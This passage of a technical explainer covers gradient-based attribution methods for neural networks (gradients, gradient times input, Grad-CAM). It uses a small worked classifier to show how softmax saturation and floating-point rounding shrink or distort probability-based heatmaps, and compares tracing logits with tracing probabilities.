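# Tracing a neural network's output back to its input, and why extreme confidence can spoil the result

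## How a backward pass scores each part of the input

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a trained model. When a neural network labels a photograph "gazelle", an attribution method scores each pixel by how much it contributed to that output. It can also score the words in a sentence or the measurements in a patient's record. These scores are called influence scores, or attributions, and drawing an image's scores over the image makes a heatmap. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* gives the example of a doctor whose software has detected an illness in an X-ray. The doctor could use a heatmap to see which pixels led to the finding and compare them with their own judgement.

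There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method makes assumptions, so a score is meaningful only with the definition behind it.

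The first methods for deep networks, which also take the least computation, score each part of the input with a backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights. Tracing an output to the training examples that shaped it is a separate problem that uses different methods.

### From input to probabilities

A classifier takes its input as a list of numbers. A colour photograph becomes three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), and a sentence becomes a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word. These numbers pass through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks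 for images mostly use convolutional layers, which slide the same small set of weights across the picture. Each of these layers outputs a stack of grids called feature maps, each showing where some pattern occurs in the image.

The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the logits into probabilities the classifier applies softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. With three classes A, B and C and logits zA, zB and zC, the probability of A is

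pA = exp(zA) / (exp(zA) + exp(zB) + exp(zC)).

A classifier small enough to work by hand will serve as the running example. It has three inputs and a single layer:

zA = 2·x1 + x3

zB = 2·x2 + x3

zC = 0

A can stand for "tiger", B for "leopard" and C for "no animal", with x1 measuring stripes, x2 spots and x3 fur. Fur raises the logits of both A and B because both animals have it. It is evidence for either cat over "no animal", but it doesn't help distinguish the two cats, which depends on stripes and spots.

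For the input (1, 0, 1), which means stripes, no spots and fur, the logits are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by the sum of 23.80 gives probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The prediction is A, with mild confidence. Even though there are no spots, B has a higher probability than C, only because of x3.

### The chain rule, run backwards

The derivative of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. In the small classifier, the formula gives these derivatives directly. Logit A changes by 2 for each unit change in x1, by 0 for x2 and by 1 for x3. A deep network's formula is too long to read this way, but each step of the network is simple, and the chain rule combines the derivatives of the steps into the derivative of the output with respect to the input.

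Suppose one input x feeds two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(2x − 1) and h2 = ReLU(4 − x), and the logit is z = 3·h1 + h2. At x = 1 both units are active. The derivatives multiply to 3 × 2 = 6 along the path through h1 and to 1 × (−1) = −1 along the path through h2, so the derivative of z with respect to x is 6 − 1 = 5. At x = 0.4 the sum inside h1 is negative, where the ReLU has zero slope, so the path through h1 contributes nothing and the derivative is −1. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the general rule that the derivative is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each path.

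A real network has too many paths to list, so the backward pass computes the same sum by working back from the output. First, a forward pass records the value of every unit. The backward pass then sets the derivative to 1 at the chosen logit and 0 at every other logit. It moves back one layer at a time, computing each unit's derivative from those already found in the layer above. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to change the weights, but attribution keeps the weights fixed and continues the pass down to the input.

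*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the backward rule for each kind of layer in an image network. A convolution passes derivatives back through the same weights in flipped order. Max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, sends the whole derivative to the position that held the largest value and nothing to its neighbours. A ReLU passes the derivative back only where its input was positive. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has an example with four units whose inputs were 1, 0, −1 and −10. Derivatives of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arrive from the layer above, and the ReLU rule turns them into 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Some methods deliberately change this rule. Deconvolution, for instance, keeps every positive derivative regardless of the unit's input, so it would keep both 0.4 and 1.1, but the result is no longer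 the derivative of anything the network computes.

This approach is fast because one backward pass computes a derivative for every input at once, whether there are three or 150,000. Methods that remove parts of the input and rerun the network need a new forward pass for each removal, and the slowest takes hours for a single image, according to Ancona and colleagues.

### The gradient

The list of derivatives of one output with respect to all the inputs is the gradient, and the simplest influence score is the gradient itself:

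score of input i = ∂z/∂xi

For logit A of the small classifier it is (2, 0, 1).

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed the gradient as an explanation for any classifier that outputs a probability. For two classes, the paper's "explanation vector" is the gradient of the positive class's probability at the given input. A positive entry means that slightly increasing that feature would raise the probability, a negative entry means that it would lower it, and the entry's size gives the strength of the effect. The vector describes the model even when its prediction is wrong.

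Their main test came from drug discovery. They trained a Gaussian process classifier (a statistical model, not a neural network) on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They computed the gradient for each of 4,512 further compounds and ranked the substructures by their average score. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19, while five known to counteract toxicity ranked near the bottom, with a mean rank of 138.

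The scores for individual compounds also showed an exception that an average would hide. Epoxide, a toxic substructure, had a positive gradient in almost all the compounds that contained it, but in almost all epoxide-containing steroids the gradient was just below zero. Steroids are immune to epoxide, as toxicologists had reported in 1983. This is better evidence than most attribution methods can offer, because the result could be checked against an independent chemical finding. However, the model was far smaller and smoother than a modern network.

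Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep image networks. They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function can approximate it near a given image, and that function's weights are the gradient. They differentiated the logit, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated the probability, and this choice matters a lot when the network is confident.

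Their network had learned only from class labels, yet its gradients carried information about where the object was. Simonyan and colleagues took the pixels with the top 5 per cent of scores as a sample of the object, used a colour-based segmentation program to extend it to the object's full outline, and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, in which systems draw boxes around objects in photographs. Their error was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained on the positions of objects. Much of their accuracy came from the segmentation program, so the result shows that high gradients tend to fall on the object but gives little evidence of how precisely they do so.

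### Gradient times input

A second score multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

score of input i = xi · ∂z/∂xi

The idea comes from linear models, where analysts have long judged a feature by its coefficient times its value. Those products add up to the whole prediction apart from the constant term. For a deep network, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate uses the slope at the actual input and assumes that the slope stays the same as the input goes to zero. It does in the small classifier, where the products for logit A are (2, 0, 1), which add up to the logit of 3. The estimate can be far off in a network whose output curves or flattens along the way.

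*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) raises two objections to multiplying the gradient by the input when the input is an image. First, an input of zero always scores zero, so if black is encoded as 0 and a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball. Second, multiplying by the image can copy a sharp edge from the photograph into the scores where the gradient has none. Maps of gradient times input look cleaner than maps of the gradient alone, but Smilkov and colleagues could not tell how much of that came from the image itself. They grant that the product makes sense as a contribution to the total score, for the same reason as in a linear model.

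### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, argue that the last convolutional layer is the best place to look, because its feature maps respond to whole parts of objects and still preserve where in the image those parts are. The method has two steps. For each feature map Ak, the k-th grid in the stack, it averages the derivative of the class's logit over all Z positions in the grid:

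wk = (1/Z) · sum over positions (i, j) of ∂z/∂Ak(i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and keeps the positive part:

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU(sum over k of wk · Ak(i, j))

Suppose one feature map has a value of 4 in the top left corner, another has a value of 2 in the bottom right, and both are zero elsewhere. If their weights are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right, and the ReLU sets the −2 to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these are likely to belong to other classes in the image. They found that maps made without this step sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less well. The grid is only 14 by 14 in the networks they used, so software enlarges it to the size of the image for display.

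Grad-CAM's formula resembles gradient times input, but it uses a late layer instead of the pixels and averages each map's gradient over positions. In a later edition of the ImageNet localisation task, with one guess allowed, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had an error of 56.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues on the same network. The gain is modest, and a map that matches where people see the object may not match what the network used.

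The methods can disagree completely on individual images. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog behind a book, which a standard network classified as a greyhound with a probability of 35 per cent. The gradient highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Extreme confidence cannot explain the disagreement, because the probability was only 35 per cent, and nobody has a correct map to compare the two against.

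### Sensitivity and contribution

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "influence", which can mean two things. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if an input moved slightly. Contribution is how much of the present output an input accounts for. For logit A at the input (1, 0, 1) the gradient and gradient times input happen to be identical. Logit B, which equals 1, separates them:

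| | x1 (stripes) | x2 (spots) | x3 (fur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient of logit A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, logit A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient of logit B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, logit B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Logit B is most sensitive to spots. But the image has no spots, so they contribute nothing to the logit, which comes entirely from fur.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first will contribute $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. The order of importance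 is reversed, and both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores local and contribution scores global, and argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want contribution. An attacker who wants to change an image's label while altering the image as little as possible needs sensitivity. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the same division and recommends comparing methods only within each group.

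Measuring an input's contribution also requires deciding what counts as its absence, because contribution is a comparison with that case. Gradient times input treats zero as absence, which makes sense for a count of spots but is questionable for a pixel, where zero means black. Other methods let the user choose the reference input, or baseline. Measuring sensitivity doesn't require a baseline, but the results can be erratic. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for a single pixel as they added imperceptible noise to an image. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives varied widely between versions.

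### From scores to a heatmap

Turning the scores into a picture requires several more decisions, which papers often mention only in passing or leave to the code. A colour image has three scores per pixel, but a heatmap shows only one. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, compared this with the mean, the plain maximum and the root mean square on images of diseased barley grains. They warn that the choice can change the meaning of the map, because two of the four options discard the sign that distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it.

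Dropping the sign is still common. *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes separate maps for positive and negative values, pointing out that a negative gradient marks a pixel that would raise the class's score if it became darker. Whether the sign is informative depends on the images. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, Smilkov and colleagues expect a positive gradient to indicate support for the class. In ordinary photographs, a ball has a negative gradient if it is darker than its background and a positive one if it is brighter, so the sign mostly reflects the lighting, and they found absolute values clearer. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared the two options on three image collections with patterns planted in known positions. All three gradient-based methods it tested did better with absolute values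 on every collection.

To turn the scores into colours, programmers usually divide them all by the largest, so that the strongest pixel in every map gets the strongest colour. The example code in *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, a tutorial for the Keras programming library, replaces negative values with zero and divides by the maximum. Smilkov and colleagues first cap the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels with enormous gradients can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

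Dividing by the maximum keeps the ratios between scores but removes their absolute size. The gradients (2, 0, 1) and (0.0002, 0, 0.0001) both become (1, 0, 0.5), so their heatmaps are identical even though the second gradient is ten thousand times smaller. Tětková and colleagues object that the strongest pixels of two images then look equally important even where their scores differ drastically, and they recommend using one scale for a whole set of images. Scaling each panel separately also hid differences in size when the inventors of integrated gradients displayed the gradients of one photograph at a series of brightness levels. Without it, the last few panels would have looked nearly black.

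An ordinary heatmap therefore doesn't show whether the scores behind it are large or vanishingly small. The picture changes only if some scores shrink more than others, or if the numbers become too small for the computer to represent.

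## Why the scores shrink and distort when the output is nearly certain

So far, the small classifier's scores have traced logits, so the backward pass has not gone through softmax. Many people trace the probability instead, because classifiers report it. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found Grad-CAM programs that start from the probability, although the method's inventors start from the logit. Lerma and Lucas warn that the gradients then tend to vanish as the output approaches saturation, where the probability is so close to 1 that it hardly responds to small changes in the input. This follows from the derivative of softmax.

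### The gradient of a probability

Write grad zc for the list of derivatives of class c's logit with respect to all the inputs, and S for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The probability of class c is exp(zc)/S, and its logarithm is simpler to differentiate:

log pc = zc − log S

The derivative of log S is the derivative of S divided by S. Each class k adds exp(zk) · grad zk to the derivative of S, and dividing by S turns exp(zk) into pk. Hence

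grad (log pc) = grad zc − sum over all classes k of pk · grad zk

The gradient of log pc is also the gradient of pc divided by pc, so multiplying both sides by pc gives the gradient of the probability itself:

grad pc = pc · (grad zc − sum over all classes k of pk · grad zk)

Because the probabilities add up to 1, grad zc can be split into one share of pk · grad zc for each class. Class c's own term then cancels, which leaves

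grad pc = pc · sum over the other classes k of pk · (grad zc − grad zk)

One more rearrangement separates size from direction. Let qk = pk/(1 − pc), which is rival k's share of the probability that class c does not have. These shares add up to 1, and

grad pc = pc · (1 − pc) · (grad zc − sum over the other classes k of qk · grad zk)

The factor pc · (1 − pc) sets the overall size of the scores. It peaks at 0.25 when the probability is one half, and falls to about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and about 0.000001 at 0.999999. Near certainty, it almost equals 1 − pc. If the class has a single rival and its logit is larger by m, 1 − pc is roughly exp(−m), so each further unit of m makes the factor about 2.7 times smaller. The gradients of the logits can grow as a network becomes more confident, but rarely enough to offset this.

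The bracketed term, which sets the direction, is the gradient of class c's logit minus a weighted average of the rivals' logit gradients, with the most weight on the most likely rival. An input scores highly if it raises class c's logit more than the rivals' logits, and scores zero if it raises all the logits equally.

Networks that choose between two classes often have a single logit z and convert it to a probability p with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the same as softmax with the other logit fixed at 0, so the gradient of p is p · (1 − p) · grad z, which has the same direction as the logit's gradient and differs only in size.

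### The small classifier at rising confidence

For class A, the tiger, the gradients of the three logits are (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The formula becomes

grad pA = pA · (pB · (2, −2, 0) + pC · (2, 0, 1))

The first term contrasts tiger with leopard. Fur has a 0 there because it raises both logits by the same amount. The second term contrasts tiger with "no animal", where fur does make a difference. Keeping the fur at 1 and the spots at 0 while increasing the stripes from 1 to 5 and then to 10 gives these results:

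| | Input (1, 0, 1) | Input (5, 0, 1) | Input (10, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B and C | 3, 1, 0 | 11, 1, 0 | 21, 1, 0 |
| 1 − pA | 0.156 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Score of x1 (stripes) | 0.264 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Score of x2 (spots) | −0.193 | −9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Score of x3 (fur) | 0.035 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scores divided by the largest | 1, −0.73, 0.13 | 1, −0.73, 0.13 | 1, −0.73, 0.13 |

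The scores shrink by a factor of about 47 million from the first input to the last, but their proportions stay the same. A heatmap that divides the scores by their maximum would look identical for all three inputs if the arithmetic were exact.

The proportions are constant here because stripes affect only the tiger's logit, so the leopard and "no animal" keep the same shares of the remaining probability. Changing the fur alters the proportions. At (10, 0, 3), the leopard is about twenty times as likely as "no animal", compared with 2.7 times before, and the rescaled scores become 1, −0.95 and 0.02. Fur almost disappears from the map because the tiger's main remaining rival, the leopard, also has fur.

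When a network is extremely confident, the direction depends on the ratios between negligible probabilities, a weakness that has nothing to do with computer arithmetic. At (10, 0, 3), the choice between leopard and "no animal" as the main rival shapes the whole map, although neither has a realistic chance of being the answer. Training does little to get those ratios right. With the usual loss function, the training signal that reaches a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, as Lerma and Lucas derive, so a rival with a probability of one in a billion gets almost no correction, whether it is sensible or absurd.

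### When the computer rounds the probability to 1

Most neural network software stores numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. This format stores a small number such as 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ with the same relative precision as 5.6, but a program can lose precision when it adds such a number to 1 or subtracts a probability from 1.

For the input (10, 0, 1), a typical softmax program first subtracts the largest logit from all three, which leaves 0, −20 and −21. Their exponentials are 1, 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ and 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The exact sum is 1.0000000028, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing by that rounded sum gives A a probability of exactly 1, while B and C still have their tiny probabilities.

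The backward pass then needs the derivative of pA with respect to each logit. Lerma and Lucas give the standard rule: pA · (1 − pA) for the class's own logit and −pA · pk for the logit of a rival k. In exact arithmetic, these derivatives are 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ for A, −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ for B and −7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for C, which add up to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, pA rounds to 1, so the derivative for A becomes 1 · (1 − 1) = 0, while the other two are unaffected.

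Multiplying by the classifier's weights carries the error down to the inputs. Stripes feed only logit A, so their score is 2 × 0 = 0. Spots feed only logit B, so their score is 2 × (−2.06 × 10⁻⁹). Fur feeds both logits, but the positive half of its score, from A, is lost, so its score is −2.06 × 10⁻⁹.

| At the input (10, 0, 1) | x1 (stripes) | x2 (spots) | x3 (fur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | −4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
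| Score in 32-bit arithmetic | 0 | −4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Exact, absolute values rescaled | 1 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 32-bit, absolute values rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The classifier is certain of "tiger" because of the stripes, but the stripes now score zero, and the score for fur has changed from positive to negative. A heatmap of absolute values would show spots as the most important feature and fur as the second, even though the image has no spots. A heatmap of positive values would be blank. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the only non-zero score is then a negative one for fur.

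The same thing happens in a network of any size. Once pc rounds to 1, the term with grad zc drops out, leaving minus the sum of the other classes' gradients, each multiplied by that class's probability, so the map contains information only about the other classes. An input that raises all the logits equally should score zero, but it gets a negative score because the positive term that would cancel the others is missing.

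In 32 bits this happens when the rivals' combined probability is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a lead of about 17 over a single rival's logit. In 64 bits the lead has to be about 37. A much smaller lead can be enough in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large language models, because any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. The scores also become inaccurate before they fail completely. In 32 bits, when 1 − pc is about one in a million, the computed value can be off by several per cent.

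With a far larger lead, the rivals' exponentials round to zero too. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when their logits are more than about 104 below the leader's, or about 87 on hardware that discards the very smallest numbers. At (60, 0, 1), the small classifier's gaps are 120 and 121, so all three scores are zero.

The first of these failures is avoidable because it comes from computing 1 − pA by subtraction. A program could instead add the probabilities of the other classes, pB + pC, and get 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ without losing accuracy. The usual backward step for softmax does not do this because it works for any function of the probabilities, not just the probability of one class.

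### Gradients that round to zero in trained networks

Researchers encountered the complete failure in 2016, in networks that had become extremely confident through defensive distillation, a method meant to protect classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs. The method trains a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a constant called the temperature, for example 100. During training, the network compensates by producing logits about 100 times larger. The method removes the division when the network is in use, but the logits stay large.

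In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner measured this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The absolute values of its logits added up to 5.8 on average after ordinary training and to 482 after distillation at a temperature of 100. Their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that in most cases the probabilities of the nine other digits rounded to 0 as 32-bit numbers, and so did the gradient. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced defensive distillation, had already reported gradients smaller by factors of up to 10³⁰.

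When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before softmax, without changing the network's weights, the gradients no longer vanished, so the cause was softmax and not the layers below it. The rounding therefore does happen in working networks. However, distilled networks are an extreme case because their training inflates the logits on purpose, so we can't tell from them how often the rounding happens in ordinary networks.

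### Cai's theorem and the axolotl

An ordinary image network can reach the same region on a single photograph. Cai (2025) gives an example in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, along with a theorem about what Grad-CAM produces when it traces a probability.

Let Ec be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class c, before the final ReLU removes negative values. The theorem states that the map for the probability of class c is

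pc · sum over the other classes k of pk · (Ec − Ek)

This is the softmax gradient formula with maps in place of gradients. It holds because every step of Grad-CAM before that ReLU is linear in the gradients, so a weighted sum of gradients produces a sum of maps with the same weights. The two gradients appear in the wrong order in the middle of the printed proof, which reverses the sign, but the final formula is correct.

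Suppose the logit map for one of two classes has a value of 4 in the top left corner of an image and 3 in the bottom right, while the map for the other class has 1 and 3. If the first class has a probability of 0.9, its probability map is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.27 in the top left and 0 in the bottom right, so the corner that supports both classes equally disappears. Cai shows the same effect on a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. When the target class was "tiger cat", the logit map also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not.

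The second photograph shows an axolotl, a kind of salamander. ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, gave "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not. Cai attributes the probability map's failure to the factors pk, which are all close to zero when pc is close to 1. He proposes adding the logit to the logarithm of the probability and tracing the sum.

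The small factors cannot be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM maps are rescaled before they are displayed. If the first class in the two-corner example had a probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, its map would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the top left and 0 in the bottom right, and dividing by the maximum would turn these values into 1 and 0. So either something in the computation went wrong after the shrinking, or the animal was in a region that supported the closest rivals just as strongly. If the computation went wrong, there are two likely causes. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability this high rounds to 1, so the axolotl's own map drops out and the negated maps of the rivals remain. The program that draws the heatmap may also fail to enlarge values this small. Whatever the cause, the probability map failed on an ordinary network and a real photograph, though this is only one example.

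### Does rescaling make small gradients harmless?

The shrinking does not matter in a heatmap of a single input as long as the arithmetic is accurate, because a heatmap shows only relative values. The small classifier's scores at (5, 0, 1) are about two thousand times smaller than at (1, 0, 1), yet 32-bit arithmetic still gets their proportions right to within about 0.1 per cent. The shrinking is also harmless for any procedure that uses only the order of the scores, such as taking the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest scores, as Simonyan and colleagues did. But rescaling the scores cannot restore a term that has rounded to zero, and it makes matters worse by enlarging whatever is left until the map looks as strong as any other.

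Some drawing programs also contain fixed constants that interfere with maps with very small values. The Grad-CAM code in AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, subtracts the map's smallest value and then divides by its largest value plus 10⁻⁷. The constant prevents division by zero and makes no visible difference to an ordinary map. If the exact scores at (10, 0, 1) went through this step with the negative score set to zero, the stripes would have a value of 0.05 instead of 1, and the picture would be almost black. An axolotl map with values near 10⁻¹⁵ would be entirely black.

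Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, has a different safeguard. If the number its plotting code will divide by is below 10⁻⁵, the code warns that the picture may be misleading. This is useful, but it checks only the size of the scores, and larger scores can also be wrong. At (4, 0, 1) the small classifier has a probability of 0.9995, which rounds to 1 in bfloat16. The scores become 0 for stripes, −6.7 × 10⁻⁴ for spots and −3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for fur. They are as distorted as the 32-bit scores at (10, 0, 1), but too large to trigger the warning.

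The size of the scores matters even in exact arithmetic when an analyst combines scores from several inputs. Suppose the tiger scores are averaged over 100 images, 99 at (5, 0, 1) and one at (1, 0, 1). The one uncertain image supplies about 96 per cent of the average score for stripes. An average of probability gradients therefore describes mainly the inputs on which the model is uncertain. If a model relies on a misleading feature, such as a watermark, and is very confident whenever the feature is present, those images will hardly affect the average. The toxicology ranking by Baehrens and colleagues was an average of this kind, so compounds with uncertain predictions would have influenced it more than the others.

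Comparing heatmaps has the same problem. On the single colour scale that Tětková and colleagues recommend, heatmaps of probability gradients would mostly show differences in confidence, and the images that the network recognises best would have the darkest heatmaps.

A related effect occurs when researchers trace outputs to training examples instead of parts of one input. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of the usual training loss contains the factor 1 − p for each token (a word or piece of a word), where p is the probability of the correct token. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of p, its gradient lacks the extra factor of p, but it still vanishes as p approaches 1. Tokens that the model predicts confidently can then contribute little to the comparison, however informative they are, so the factor distorts comparisons even when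 no heatmap is involved.

Rescaling also fails when the scores are supposed to add up to the change in the output, as the products in gradient times input are. In the small classifier, an input of all zeros gives each class a probability of one third. Changing the input to (10, 0, 1) raises the tiger's probability by two thirds, but the products add up to only 5.7 × 10⁻⁸, about twelve million times too small. Multiplying them all by twelve million would correct the total but wouldn't make the individual shares more reliable, because they would still come from the slope at one point on an almost flat part of the curve.

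### How often language models are nearly certain

A language model writes one token at a time and computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary at every step. A user can trace each of these probabilities back to the preceding text, so a single answer can involve thousands of separate attributions. In many of them, the output is nearly certain.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, produced while reasoning about problems from a mathematics competition. For each token they computed the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. The entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64 per cent of the tokens. In those cases the most likely token must have a probability above 0.998, and the factor p · (1 − p) is below 0.0013, at least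 190 times smaller than its peak.

Other models show a similar pattern. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens from three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on seven datasets. The 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. Both results come from step-by-step reasoning, which contains many predictable pieces of formulas and words, so the share may differ in other text.

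Users can easily overlook whether a tool traces a logit or a probability. *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a tutorial for the language-model attribution toolkit Inseq, explains that Inseq traces the next token's probability by default, on the grounds that converting logits to probabilities does not affect the scores. The softmax formula contradicts this, even when confidence is not extreme. At (1, 0, 1), where the small classifier is only 84 per cent sure, the scores for the tiger's logit are (2, 0, 1) and those for its probability are (0.264, −0.193, 0.035). The score for spots changes from zero to the second largest in magnitude.

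The shrinking affects some types of token more than others, which matters when a user compares attributions across a whole answer on one scale. Wang and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest entropy mostly complete a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression, while those with the highest are often connecting words such as "however" and "thus". Probability gradients would tend to make the connecting words look strongly dependent on the earlier text and the completions look almost independent of it. This can mislead the user, because a completion can depend entirely on the earlier text, and that dependence may be why the model gives it a probability near 1.

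Whether the scores are also distorted depends on the number format. In 32 bits, the token's own term, which is the main one, disappears only when the probability is within about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, and an entropy below 0.01 does not guarantee that. In bfloat16, an entropy below 0.01 is enough to make the term disappear, so a program that kept the softmax probabilities in that format would lose it for more than half of the tokens in the sample from Qwen3-8B. Converting the logits to 32 bits before softmax would prevent this for all but the most confident predictions.

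## Which output to trace: probability, logit, log-odds or a contrast between classes

Softmax causes the shrinking, so the most common remedy is to leave it out and start the backward pass at the logit, as Simonyan and colleagues did with pixel gradients and Selvaraju and colleagues did with Grad-CAM. The argument for this remedy relies partly on the fact that the logit does not flatten as the probability approaches 1. It also assumes that the logit is the network's actual result and that softmax merely converts it to a more convenient scale, which is doubtful because many different sets of logits produce exactly the same probabilities.

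### The case for the logit

In the small classifier, the gradient of logit A is (2, 0, 1) at every input, whether A's probability is 0.84 or three billionths less than 1. In a deep network, the logit can still stop responding to an input if units inside the network have reached a plateau, but softmax no longer adds to the problem.

Tracing the logit also makes scores easier to compare between inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which compares an input with a baseline and divides the change in the output among the parts of the input. They give the example of a sigmoid applied to x1 + x2, which outputs 0.5 at the baseline, where both inputs are zero. If x1 is 50 and x2 is 0, the output is almost 1 and DeepLIFT assigns the whole rise of 0.5 to x1. If both inputs are 100, the output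 is again almost 1, but DeepLIFT splits the rise equally, so x1's contribution falls to 0.25 even though its value has doubled. Tracing the sum before the sigmoid gives x1 contributions of 50 and 100 instead, so Shrikumar and colleagues advise tracing the layer before the final sigmoid or softmax.

This advice is sound for a single sigmoid because each probability corresponds to exactly one logit, log(p/(1−p)), which contains the same information on a different scale. In a softmax over several classes, a class's probability does not correspond to exactly one logit.

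### Adding the same quantity to every logit

Let g(x) be any function of the input, and add it to every logit. Every exponential is then multiplied by exp(g), which cancels:

exp(zc + g) / (sum over k of exp(zk + g)) = exp(zc) / (sum over k of exp(zk)) = pc

The probabilities stay the same for every possible input. The gradient of the logit does not:

grad (zc + g) = grad zc + grad g

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that an individual logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. They reason that since g can be any function, its gradient can be any pattern, so someone can make the logit heatmap look like anything without changing any predictions.

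The small classifier shows how misleading the result can be. Subtracting 2·x1 from all three logits gives

zA = x3

zB = 2·x2 − 2·x1 + x3

zC = −2·x1

At the input (5, 0, 1), the logits are now 1, −9 and −10 instead of 11, 1 and 0. The gaps between them are the same, so the probabilities are too. Stripes still decide the prediction, but now by lowering the "leopard" and "no animal" logits instead of raising the "tiger" logit. The gradient of logit A is now (0, 0, 1), so a heatmap based on it would highlight only the fur.

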